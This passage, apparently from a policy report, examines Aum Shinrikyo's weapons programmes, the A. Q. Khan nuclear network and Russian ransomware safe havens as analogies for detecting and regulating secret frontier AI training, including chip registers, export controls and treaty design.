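Casualty figures vary with the method of counting. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives eight dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto, based on trial records. It gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo, counting everyone who received victims' benefits. Recent accounts put the Tokyo deaths at 14. Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred people suffered serious physical injuries there. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* puts the death toll from all of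 Aum's attacks at 27.

### What money could not buy

The biological programme failed completely. Aum produced about 450 tonnes of liquid in 1990, but a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned did not become ill. Later genetic tests showed that the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. Endo had trained with viruses and had little practical experience of the bacteria the programme used.

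Danzig and colleagues explain the difference between the two programmes partly by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from books. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the study's launch, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He added that a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Chemists can also test a product within an hour, while Aum's biologists never found out exactly what they had made or why it did not work.

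Even the chemists succeeded only on a small scale. Tsuchiya made sarin in his laboratory, but Aum's factory, which Asahara's deputies designed to produce 70 tonnes, never completed the process. Builders had rushed the work, pipes leaked, and Aum shut the plant in December 1994 after a series of accidents. Nakagawa blamed managers who tried to run a laboratory process at factory scale without understanding what would have to change. Danzig and colleagues concluded in their 2011 first edition that the factory had made a little sarin, but they changed their minds after further interviews. Their correction shows how hard it is to judge a secret programme, even years after it ended.

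Secrecy made Aum's shortage of skilled people worse. A company that lacks a bacteriologist can advertise for one, but Aum gave each job to whichever trusted believer seemed most suitable. Its leaders also preferred making equipment to buying it, partly to avoid attention, and the home-made equipment kept breaking down.

Junior members who saw a problem could do little about it. When one warned Murai that a truck built for spraying sarin would catch fire, Murai told him to continue. The truck caught fire during the attack, and the driver nearly died of sarin poisoning. Tsuchiya complained in 1994 that less skilled superiors had imposed a worse method on him, and received a severe reprimand. Endo, who blamed the sprayers for his programme's failures, kept it through years of them because he ranked high in the group, largely for his religious achievements and fundraising.

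Aum's members risked much more by objecting than Volkswagen's engineers, who had risked their careers. After the Sakamoto murders left Nakagawa depressed, Asahara locked him for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Another of the murderers ran away with $1.5 million of Aum's money and later bargained with Asahara to keep some of it in return for staying quiet. A government that offers rewards to informants may have to offer more than the people they could expose would pay for their silence.

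### What the police knew

Sakamoto's relatives found an Aum badge in his flat in 1989. An Aum follower also gave the police a tip about his disappearance, according to *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Takashi Kakimi's 2025 book. Kakimi, who headed criminal investigations at the National Police Agency, told The Japan Times (2025) that when he took the post in September 1993, the agency did not consider Aum dangerous. Yet that summer, people living near an Aum building in Tokyo had complained about a foul smell. Police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack, Bleek reports.

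After the Matsumoto attack, local police concentrated on an innocent resident who kept weedkiller at home. By August 1994 other officers had noticed that one of the victims was a judge in a case involving Aum, and that a company linked to Aum had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. In October the police collected soil near Aum's buildings at Mount Fuji, where neighbours had reported fumes and dead plants. On 16 November their laboratory found a substance that sarin leaves behind when it breaks down.

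The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) gives Kakimi's account of what happened next. Nine days after the soil result, his bureau had a plan for a search by 600 investigators. On 15 December senior officials discussed the plan for an hour and decided it was too early to search. They did not set a date until 17 March, when they chose 22 March. They were still arguing about the arrangements on 19 March, and Aum attacked the next morning.

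The police had therefore had the soil result for 124 days, long enough for a secret developer to finish four month-long training runs.

### Why they waited

Making poison gas was not a crime in Japan. The police could investigate Aum for murder or kidnapping, but traces of sarin in the soil did not prove either. The police plan relied on two cases in which Aum had allegedly held people against their will, but Kakimi says the police lacked the evidence to make arrests.

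Jurisdiction was another obstacle. Japan's police forces are organised by prefecture, and those with cases against Aum were too small for a raid of this size. Tokyo's force had the people and equipment but no case until 28 February 1995, when Aum members kidnapped a notary's employee in the city. The employee died in captivity. Officials also feared for their officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the military.

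Aum's status as a religion also protected it. Tokyo's government at first refused to recognise the group because parents complained that it was taking their children. Followers then confronted officials and threatened to sue the governor, and in August 1989 Tokyo gave in. Recognition brought tax advantages and legal safeguards against state interference. Japan had adopted these safeguards after the war partly because its pre-war governments had persecuted religious movements, and that history gave the police reason to be careful.

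Even an informant might not have revealed how dangerous Aum was. Besides its chemical work, the group looked for uranium in Australia and discussed weapons from science fiction. Danzig and colleagues point out that someone who knew only about the uranium would have thought the group strange but harmless, while someone who had seen only the chemical work would have thought it formidable.

### Pressure that helped and a leak that did not

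Public attention and even half-hearted police work disrupted the programme. In 1990 the officers who arrested three leaders for land fraud had no idea Aum was building a chemical plant on the land, but Aum assumed a larger raid was coming and destroyed the evidence. In 1993 complaints about the smell forced Endo's team out of Tokyo. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin, and Aum disposed of its stock. It then had to make a new batch in a hurry for the subway attack. That batch was about half as pure as the sarin it had used in Matsumoto, which probably saved many lives.

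But the planned raid also set off the attack. Aum learned of the raid and tried to stop it by attacking the subway stations nearest police headquarters. Kakimi's book reveals that six followers served in the Tokyo police, and the Senate staff found that soldiers who belonged to Aum had passed on information about the raid. According to WWRN's *Aum tip preceded attack*, Takaji Kunimatsu, then head of the National Police Agency, later said he had heard shortly before the attack that Aum might act because it expected a search.

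A secret AI developer who got the same warning could copy the model to another country within hours. Frequent, routine inspections of data centres would interrupt illegal projects, as the land-fraud arrests did, and a single leak would be less likely to ruin a case.

### The laws that followed

In April 1995 parliament made it a crime to produce or possess sarin, so the police could now act before anyone was harmed. A court removed Aum's status as a religious corporation later that year, and from 1996 prefectural police could more easily pursue organised crime outside their own areas. But in 1997 an independent commission refused the government's request to dissolve the group altogether, because it did not think Aum was still dangerous enough.

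A 1999 law instead lets officials monitor and inspect groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. They were still using it in March 2025, when they tried to inspect the flat of Asahara's widow and son, and police searched it the following month after she reportedly refused, according to Adnkronos' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026). The sarin ban is the better model for AI because it applies before anyone has been hurt.

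### Two readings for AI

Aum's record offers some reassurance. Rosenau (2001) stressed in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the group failed to build a biological weapon despite its money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. AI training also takes practical skill, and a method can fail at full scale, as Tsuchiya's process did in the factory. Arcee managed with about 30 people of its own, but it could choose them for their ability and hire other companies to help. A sect would have to find skilled staff among its believers, and its leader might not listen to them.

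How far Aum got supports the opposite reading. It killed people in Matsumoto, came under suspicion, and still had nine months to prepare a larger attack. Nakagawa believed it would have achieved mass production within a few more years. This is one man's guess, and the state of the factory casts doubt on it, but Aum did improve its equipment after each failure. Bleek thinks its biological programme failed as much because Aum bungled it as because the task was hard, and that a later group might be more competent.

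AI development resembles Aum's chemical programme more than its biological one on the points that separated the two. AI researchers publish many of their methods, along with working software and whole models. Developers can also measure progress throughout a training run and try the finished model on public tests, so a team would not spend years unsure whether it had made anything. A failed run costs money but does not expose anyone to poison.

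An open-weight model running on the group's own chips could also supply some of the missing skill. It could explain an error or give the second opinion that Endo's colleagues could not seek outside Aum, but it could not make a leader like Murai accept the answer. Epoch AI's tests suggested that such help would be more useful for copying known work than for overtaking the frontier. The reassuring reading of Aum's case is therefore stronger for a sect that wants to build the world's best model than for one that only wants to pass 10^24 FLOP.

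Such a sect might also be harder to catch than Aum. Japan's police had dead plants, a missing lawyer and a kidnapping to investigate, and they cited the kidnapping in the warrant for the March raid. If a group quietly trained a model on legally bought chips, police would have nothing similar to investigate and could get a warrant only if the training itself were a crime.

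## The A. Q. Khan network: firms that sold nuclear technology from permissive countries

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, spread his work over several countries, unlike Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make its weapons itself in one country with capable police. From the late 1980s until 2003, Khan and a group of businessmen sold Iran, Libya and North Korea equipment for enriching uranium. Much of Libya's order came from ordinary workshops, some of them in countries where no law controlled the parts. Khan's customers were governments, while a secret AI developer would buy for itself, so the case is better evidence about suppliers and their host states than about developers.

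### From buyer to seller

Natural uranium contains too little of the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges increase the proportion of that form by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and a plant needs thousands of them. The same machines can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a laboratory that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a European enrichment company. A colleague, Frits Veerman, noticed that Khan kept asking for more information and had sensitive documents at home. Veerman reported his suspicions, but nobody acted on them and he lost his job. In 2020, more than 40 years later, a Dutch authority for whistleblowers recognised what he had done.

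India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Khan returned to Pakistan the following year with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and was soon running the country's enrichment programme. Western governments restricted nuclear exports, so he bought equipment discreetly through middlemen, many of them European engineers.

He later used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology. One of the most detailed official accounts is the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), which relies heavily on what Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, told the police. Tahir had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. He said that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

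Libya approached Khan in 1997 and eventually ordered 10,000 centrifuges. By most estimates, it paid roughly $100 million for them. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when Khan was exposed, later wrote that Khan had also sent nearly two dozen centrifuges to North Korea.

### Work divided among countries

Khan could not fill Libya's order with Pakistan's used machines. The network had to make new ones, and it split the work.

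| Place | People or firms | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Tahir and several trading companies | Received parts and sent them on to Libya |
| Malaysia | Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) | Made aluminium parts |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco | Found components in Europe and supplied SCOPE's machines |
| Turkey | Gunas Jireh and Selim Alguadis | Supplied castings and electrical equipment |
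| South Africa | Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, and local engineers | Arranged pipework |

The Malaysian police described a loose network with no fixed hierarchy. Some suppliers had worked with Khan since the 1980s and probably knew what he wanted. Others thought they were selling parts for oil drilling or water treatment.

The police account is incomplete, and the network had got further than Tahir knew or was willing to admit. The account says Lerch failed to obtain the South African pipes even though Libya had paid. But in September 2004, seven months after it was published, South African police found eleven shipping containers of equipment for an enrichment plant at an engineering works south of Johannesburg.

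### What the Malaysian factory knew

SCOPE had a permanent staff of about 30 at a factory near Kuala Lumpur. Tahir offered it an order worth 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million, for what he said were parts for the oil and gas industry. In April 2002 Urs Tinner joined as a technical consultant and set up the machines. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not a controlled material, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. It cut the aluminium into shape and sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments.

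The police showed photographs of the parts to experts at Malaysia's nuclear regulator, who replied that the parts could fit "many industrial or home components". The experts could not identify the machine without seeing much more of it.

Tinner's behaviour was more suspicious. He took back each drawing once the part was finished and deleted the technical files from the company's computers, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He also had a delivery meant for one Dubai company sent to another. When he left in October 2003, he took a hard disk and his own personnel file with him.

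The police concluded that Tahir and Tinner had misled SCOPE. That is plausible, but the police were investigating a company with powerful connections. The prime minister's son, Kamaluddin Abdullah, was one of three investors who controlled its parent company, according to Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman*. The police also stressed that the order was a one-off outside SCOPE's core business, but the firm had no production facility before 2001, and Tinner installed much of its equipment. In 2009 the US State Department sanctioned the parent company's chief executive, Shah Hakim Zain, who fought to clear his name. These facts don't prove that SCOPE's managers knew what the order was for.

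Their knowledge might not have mattered under Malaysian nuclear law. The police pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required Malaysia to report nuclear material, not machine parts, and that Malaysia's atomic energy law did not cover the parts either. They added that most of the people involved came from European countries with stricter rules. Those countries did control nuclear exports, but their citizens could do the sensitive work in Malaysia and Dubai.

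A secret AI developer's suppliers could be just as ignorant. A firm that installs cooling equipment, for example, does not need to know what the building is for.

### Twenty-eight years of suspicion

Dutch officials suspected Khan by 1975. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had twice asked the Netherlands not to arrest him, because the agency preferred to watch him. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a procedural point.

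By 2000 British intelligence had evidence that Khan was supplying Libya, according to an official review led by Lord Butler in 2004. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, said American spies had penetrated the network over several years. Urs Tinner later told Swiss television that he had been an informant. If that is true, he may have passed the drawings he removed from SCOPE to the CIA, and what the Malaysian police took for covering his tracks could have been spying.

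In October 2003 American and British officials learned that the German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The owner agreed to divert the ship to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed five containers. The Malaysian police listed about 25,000 parts from them, including 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of Libya's order. The rotating parts, which are much harder to make, were missing.

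Even this well-informed operation did not stop every shipment. Tahir said that a Turkish consignment for Libya on the same ship got through, and that he sent another shipment through Dubai two weeks later without trouble.

Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its weapons programmes. The seizure made denial difficult, but Libya might have disarmed anyway, because it wanted an end to sanctions and had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March. Libyan officials then gave inspectors documents and described their suppliers, exposing much of the rest of the network. Investigators of a secret AI project could not count on a customer's cooperation, because the developer itself would be the customer.

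Governments had several reasons to wait. The United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan in the 1980s and against al-Qaeda after September 2001. Khan was a national hero, so any Pakistani leader who punished him would lose political support. Intelligence agencies also feared that arresting one middleman would warn the others and endanger informants. Butler's review describes officials weighing this risk against Libya's progress until early 2003, when they decided they had to act.

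The delay gave the network more time to supply Libya. By Tahir's account, it flew uranium and complete centrifuges from Pakistan to Libya in 2001 and 2002, and set up production at SCOPE during the same period. But most of what Libya received was heavy equipment, and American aircraft were able to carry away the most sensitive items in January 2004.

Information was harder to recover than equipment. Investigators later found digital designs for nuclear weapons on the Tinners' computers, and nobody knows how many other copies exist. A trained AI model is more like those designs than like a centrifuge. An agency that watched a secret developer for three years could identify all its suppliers and still be unable to retrieve every copy of the model.

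### What Pakistan's government knew

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said the government had not authorised his sales. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, he named middlemen in Sri Lanka, Germany and the Netherlands. *AQ Khan Revelations*, a summary by the American nonprofit NTI, cites press reports that he told Pakistani intelligence he had wanted to help other Muslim countries defend themselves. That motive could not explain his dealings with North Korea.

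Khan's confession is weak evidence that the Pakistani state didn't know what he was doing. He confessed under pressure, was pardoned the next day, and later retracted the confession. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. His laboratory was one of the most closely guarded places in the country, and the army was responsible for its security. Two containers of centrifuges could hardly have left unless someone in authority approved the shipment or failed to check it.

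The case for negligence is much stronger. Khan controlled his own budget and purchases with little supervision, which had suited Pakistan while he was buying for its bomb. Musharraf removed him as head of the laboratory in March 2001, after American complaints and suspicions of his own. But the network continued for more than two years afterwards and, according to Tahir's dates, at least one flight carried centrifuges to Libya at about the time of Khan's removal or later.

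The evidence of complicity differs by customer:

- **North Korea:** Pakistan bought missile technology from North Korea in the 1990s, so the state had something to gain from an exchange. Pakistani officials say they paid in cash. In 2008 Khan said the army had supervised a flight that carried centrifuges there in 2000, but by then he had every reason to share the blame.
- **Iran:** Robert Oakley, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, recalled that the army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, had spoken to him of nuclear cooperation with Iran. Beg denied offering any.
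- **Libya:** Most of the manufacturing took place outside Pakistan and the payments went to private middlemen, which suggests a business more than a government programme. The flights are the main evidence against this view.

No public document shows that Pakistan's government ordered any of the sales. Complicity by part of the army is most likely in the sales to North Korea, while negligence explains most of the trade with Libya. Foreign governments had reason to accept the official story whether or not it was true, because they wanted Pakistan's cooperation more than they wanted to establish who was responsible.

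### Short sentences

Khan remained under house arrest until a Pakistani court lifted it in 2009. He died in 2021 without standing trial. Malaysian authorities arrested Tahir in May 2004 under a law that allowed indefinite detention without trial, Dawn reported at the time. They released him after four years.

A German court sentenced Lerch to five and a half years in 2008, but credited him with the time he had already spent in custody. A South African court gave Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer, an 18-year suspended sentence. The three Tinners accepted convictions in Switzerland in 2012 and served no further time. Urs, who said he had helped to expose the network, had already spent more than four years in detention, longer than most of its other members.

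Secret intelligence made the prosecutions harder. The Swiss government destroyed many of the files in the Tinner case before trial, saying it did so to keep weapon designs from spreading. Critics suspected that it also wanted to protect the CIA. A government that used informants against a secret AI developer would face a similar choice between holding a public trial and protecting its sources. It would also have to decide what to do with a seized model used as evidence.

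### A duty for every state

The UN Security Council responded on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution binds all UN members because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. A 2004 briefing from Chatham House, a British research institute, lists three main obligations. States must give no support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use these weapons. They must also control related materials, including by guarding them and checking exports.

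Before Resolution 1540, countries without strict export controls could stay outside the groups that had them. *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2021), by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific nuclear experts, notes that the older rules were guidelines for about 40 states. The resolution made controls compulsory everywhere, though many governments lacked the experience to know which laws they needed.

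Some states objected to the method. India complained that the Council was legislating for the whole world and asked who would "monitor the monitors", according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The Center also describes a continuing dispute over what counts as "appropriate" in the requirement that states adopt "appropriate" and "effective" measures. The resolution contains no sanctions for states that do too little.

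The United States had already started the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to stop suspicious shipments. Five months earlier, a Spanish warship had boarded a vessel carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because no law forbade the delivery. Participating governments agree to search ships in their ports or flying their flags, share intelligence and hold joint exercises. The initiative is voluntary and gives nobody a new right to board foreign ships at sea. China, Russia and others insisted that Resolution 1540 did not create such a right either, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

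The Bush administration presented the *BBC China* seizure as a success for the initiative, though one of its officials later described it as a separate operation. The seizure depended on precise intelligence, a willing shipowner and a friendly port. These could also stop a cargo of AI chips, but not a model sent over the internet.

### Fifty-six per cent of the boxes

The latest full review of Resolution 1540, from 2022, put implementation at 56%, about six per cent more than in 2016. The Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024) explains that this figure is the share of boxes filled in on a large table of possible measures. It does not measure whether the laws work. If the increase was six percentage points, the table would be full in about 2066 at the same rate.

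Other figures suggest that compliance is wide but shallow. By March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report and 157 had named an official to contact, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. But when researchers tried to survey such contacts in 2020, they reached 105 and only 34 replied, many of them unsure what their job was.

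The committee that oversees the resolution has little power. Its experts cannot approach a government uninvited, and Russia opposes giving them more freedom. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled in March, and the committee had no chair because the Council could not agree on who would lead its committees. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) traces the deadlock mainly to a dispute over sanctions on Iran, one of Khan's customers. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the deadlock was still unresolved in mid-August. Council presidents have carried out only the most urgent of the chairs' duties.

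Thomas Wuchte, who coordinated American work on the resolution from 2006 to 2012, is more positive. In *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (Wuchte, 2024), he argues that states accepted the committee because it offered help instead of punishment, and that the best sign of success is that no terrorists appear to have weapons of mass destruction. This is hard to credit to the resolution, since terrorists rarely had such weapons before it either.

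New laws in the countries that Khan's network used are better evidence. The United Arab Emirates adopted an export-control law in 2007, and Malaysia did so in 2010. Malaysia's police would now have an offence to investigate, but the law took six years. Alleged smugglers of AI chips have since sent their goods through the country.

### What a rule for AI would have to define

A rule similar to Resolution 1540 could require every state to outlaw secret frontier training and control the hardware used for it. Resolution 1540 was able to leave many details to existing treaties and national lists of controlled goods, but a rule for AI would have to specify more of them itself.

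| Question | Resolution 1540 | A rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Making, acquiring or using certain weapons | Training above a FLOP limit without permission, with a method for counting divided runs and post-training |
| Which goods are controlled? | Those in treaties and on national lists | Chips above a set number and speed, rented computing power and possibly model weights |
| Who is covered? | Anyone acting without a state's lawful authority | The same people, with a test of what counts as authority |
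| What must states do? | Take "appropriate" and "effective" measures | Meet stated minimums, such as a chip register, inspections and penalties |

The first row is harder to apply to AI because thousands of companies have lawful uses for AI chips, while no private person has a lawful use for a nuclear weapon. States would therefore have to license the training they permit and set similar limits in each country.

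Whether a seller or developer acted with state authority would matter most where the host state was suspected of complicity. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Khan fits this definition if he acted alone, but not if Pakistan lawfully authorised his sales. If an AI treaty used the same definition, a company could produce a government contract and claim to be exempt. The treaty's drafters could prevent this by applying the limits to everyone and accepting only permits that a state had declared in advance to the other parties.

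They would also have to decide what a supplier must find out. If the offence required proof that a seller knew about the banned training, companies in SCOPE's position could protect themselves by asking no questions. A compulsory register of chip purchases would avoid this problem, because an inspector could show a breach without proving what anyone knew. The register would also help banks, and it should cover brokers and goods in transit, since Khan's parts passed through Dubai.

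Inspectors could then test the controls, for example by trying to buy 1,000 chips through a new company that gives a false purpose for the order. This would show more about how well a country's controls work than a completed table. Some body would need the authority to order such tests, however, and the 1540 committee is a poor candidate. Wuchte wrote in 2024 that the committee had been reluctant even to discuss extending controls to AI. States could create a separate body by treaty, but its rules would bind only the states that joined, and a developer could look for suppliers in states that hadn't.

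## Russian ransomware groups and the state that tolerates them

Developers and their suppliers could settle in a country that has not joined an agreement. Russia's ransomware groups show how much protection a powerful host can give. Foreign police have named many of their leaders and published their photographs, but the Russian constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. Other governments have therefore spent years trying to weaken the groups from a distance.

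Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Many groups also copy the files and threaten to publish them. In the larger groups, a core team maintains the software and a website for stolen data, while outsiders called affiliates break into companies and share the ransoms with the core team.

### An informal bargain

*Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by the American cybersecurity company Recorded Future, describes an unwritten bargain between these groups and the Russian authorities. The groups avoid victims in Russia and other former Soviet states. Some pay bribes, and some give the intelligence services information or do jobs for them. In return, the authorities mostly leave them alone. Since May 2024, ransomware groups have also forbidden attacks on China, India, Brazil and other members of the BRICS bloc, which suggests that they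 pay attention to Russia's diplomacy.

Russia protects these groups selectively. In September 2024 the United States sanctioned Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange that allegedly laundered ransoms, and its operator, Sergey Ivanov. About a week later Russian investigators announced that they had arrested nearly 100 people and seized roubles worth $16 million. Recorded Future argues that nobody could prepare a case of that size in a week, so the authorities had probably been watching Cryptex for some time. If so, they had knowingly tolerated it.

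In contrast, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four members of the Trickbot hacking group whom German police had put on the EU's most-wanted list. Recorded Future suggests that launderers have little to offer the intelligence services, while hackers can supply stolen documents. That is plausible, but bribery or rivalry between Russian agencies could also explain the difference.

### What the Conti chats revealed

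Some of the best evidence comes from the criminals' own messages. Conti, a ransomware group that grew out of Trickbot, declared its support for the Russian government when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0* (2023). Within days, someone leaked a large archive of its internal chats.

In the leaked messages, a senior Conti member known as Professor gave a list to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. He also knew that his contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, wanted information about COVID-19. Conti allegedly targeted members of Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In July 2020 Conti broke into Academi, an American military contractor, and the Russian government apparently received some of the files. Outsiders don't know whether officials ordered that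 attack or Conti's members volunteered.

The members did not expect outsiders to read these messages, so they had little reason to write propaganda. But they may have boasted to one another about their connections. Recorded Future describes the evidence that officials gave them tasks as anecdotal.

Russia could keep foreign police away from Conti but could not stop somebody from copying its messages and publishing them anonymously. A secret AI developer in a safe haven would run the same risk of a leak, especially if it recruited people from several countries and a war or political dispute divided them.

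### Evil Corp and its protector

Evil Corp, a Moscow group built around the family of its leader, Maksim Yakubets, extorted at least $300 million in a little over a decade. *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper by Britain's National Crime Agency, says that before 2019 Russian intelligence services ordered the group to spy on and attack NATO countries. Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB officer, helped the group build its relationships with the intelligence services.

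In December 2019 the United States indicted Yakubets and another member and sanctioned the group. Benderskiy then provided security for its senior members and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them. *Operation Cronos continues*, an analysis by the British cybersecurity company Sophos, says the group's other links to the state are less clear and seem to date from before 2019. Russia was therefore complicit in the operations its agencies ordered, but may only have tolerated the later extortion.

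The sanctions hurt Evil Corp mainly by giving victims who knew they were dealing with the group a strong reason not to pay, since American companies may not legally pay a sanctioned group. Evil Corp responded by hiding its identity. In 2020 and 2021 it released at least five new kinds of ransomware under different names. One brought in a $40 million ransom, the largest known at the time. Some members later used software from LockBit, a rival group.

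In the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), a senior NCA official said that the harm attributed to the group had "reduced significantly" since 2019. The NCA was judging its own work, since it had helped with the American action. The attributed harm would also fall if Evil Corp's members became better at working under other names.

The United States has offered $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's arrest, but he remains free. The reward is about one-sixtieth of what his group extorted. Even if an informant in Moscow revealed his address, only the Russian police could arrest him there.

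### The REvil arrests

In January 2022 the FSB detained 14 alleged members of REvil, a group behind some of the largest ransomware attacks of 2021. *Russia frees REvil hackers after sentencing* notes that the United States had warned that it would act against the hackers itself. Russia was then massing troops near Ukraine and negotiating with Washington. It invaded six weeks later, and talks on cybercrime soon ended.

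Jones (2025) reported in The Register, a technology news site, that Russia is not thought to have extradited any of the suspects, perhaps because the negotiations had failed. *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering* (Paganini, 2024) reports that a military court in St Petersburg convicted four men of illegally handling payments in October 2024, and also convicted two of them of spreading malware. All four received several years in prison.

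In June 2025 another court in the city sentenced four more REvil members to five years but released them immediately because of time already served in custody. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* says their victims were mainly American. However, the charges concerned fraud and malware, not the ransomware attacks that had made REvil famous.

Recorded Future describes the REvil sentences as suspended and cites them as evidence of Russian leniency, but the court reports don't support this. The four men the court released in June 2025 had spent about three years and five months in detention. Russian law can count each day of pre-trial detention as a day and a half of a sentence, so that was enough to cover their five-year sentences. Still, an American court sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of REvil whom Poland had arrested at its border,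 to almost 14 years and ordered him to repay $16 million.

The arrests show that Russia could find and detain these men when it wanted to. The timing suggests that it used the arrests to bargain with Washington and lost interest when the talks failed. One episode cannot prove the motive, but other governments should expect similar offers from a state that shelters an AI developer. Such a state could close the project in return for concessions and secretly keep a copy of the model.

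### Seizing servers and destroying trust

In February 2024, police from more than ten countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group, in Operation Cronos. They also arrested affiliates and froze cryptocurrency. The NCA took over the website where LockBit had published stolen data and used it to expose the group, revealing that LockBit had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. This gave future victims less reason to pay. Affiliates now had to worry that the police knew who they were.

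Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) report in a Chatham House study, *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, that security analysts thought the operation had damaged affiliates' trust in LockBit even outside Western countries. Six months later, British police arrested two people linked to an affiliate, France secured the arrest of a suspected developer, and Spain detained one of the main people behind the group's servers. But LockBit had new websites within a week of the operation, and affiliates could join a competitor.

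Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, targeted the groups' suppliers. Police in Europe and North America shut down networks of hijacked computers, money-laundering services such as Cryptex, and "loaders", which are programs that install other malware on a victim's computer. They also published videos urging individual suspects to come forward.

Ransomware groups became more careful about recruits after that. Some demanded a deposit of about $5,000, and many preferred Russian speakers, whom they considered less likely to be foreign agents. But Recorded Future counted at least 21 new affiliate programmes between the start of Endgame and September 2025. Suppliers recovered too. In May 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on the owners of Stark Industries, a company that rented servers to hackers. By September the company had rebranded and moved its assets to related companies, according to Krebs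 on Security, a cybersecurity news site.

Arresting individual hackers when they travel abroad has produced the clearest results against them. Hakmeh and colleagues report that South Korea and Italy extradited Russians linked to the Phobos ransomware. But in August 2024 the United States sent two convicted hackers, Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin, back to Russia in a prisoner exchange.

### Less money from more attacks

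Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, and Chainalysis, a company that traces it, estimates the total each year. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* reports that payments fell by about 8% in 2025, to roughly $820 million, while the number of attacks that groups claimed rose by about 50%. It was the second annual fall in a row, and only 28% of victims paid, a record low, according to BeInCrypto's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*. Income per claimed attack, compared with the year before, was:

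0.92 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.61

Groups therefore earned about 39% less for each attack they claimed. The true fall may be smaller, because some claims are false. When a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 published its first list of 64 victims, 56 of them had already appeared on other groups' lists. Chainalysis also attributes part of the fall in income to victims becoming better at recovering from attacks. The police operations probably helped reduce the groups' income but did not stop new attacks.

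The same tools would affect a secret AI developer differently, as the table shows.

| Tool | Effect on ransomware groups | Likely effect on an AI developer in a safe haven |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Victims become less willing to pay | Foreign suppliers and banks refuse its business, but it has no ransoms to lose |
| Server seizures | Groups lose websites and data, then rebuild | Little, if its chips are in the host country |
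| Damage to reputation | Affiliates and victims lose trust | Little, because it needs no affiliates or customers |
| Rewards | Yakubets is still free | May produce information, but not an arrest |
| Arrests during travel | Several extraditions | A serious risk for staff who want to leave the country |

Ransomware groups need foreign victims for as long as they operate, which gives other governments repeated chances to interfere. A secret AI developer would need foreign suppliers mainly for its chips. Outside pressure could do much less once it had them, so governments would have to act while it was still buying.

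### When a private act becomes the state's own

If Russia were legally responsible for a ransomware attack, the victim's government could demand compensation. It could also take countermeasures to make Russia stop. These are proportionate acts that would normally be unlawful. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on responsibility in 2001.

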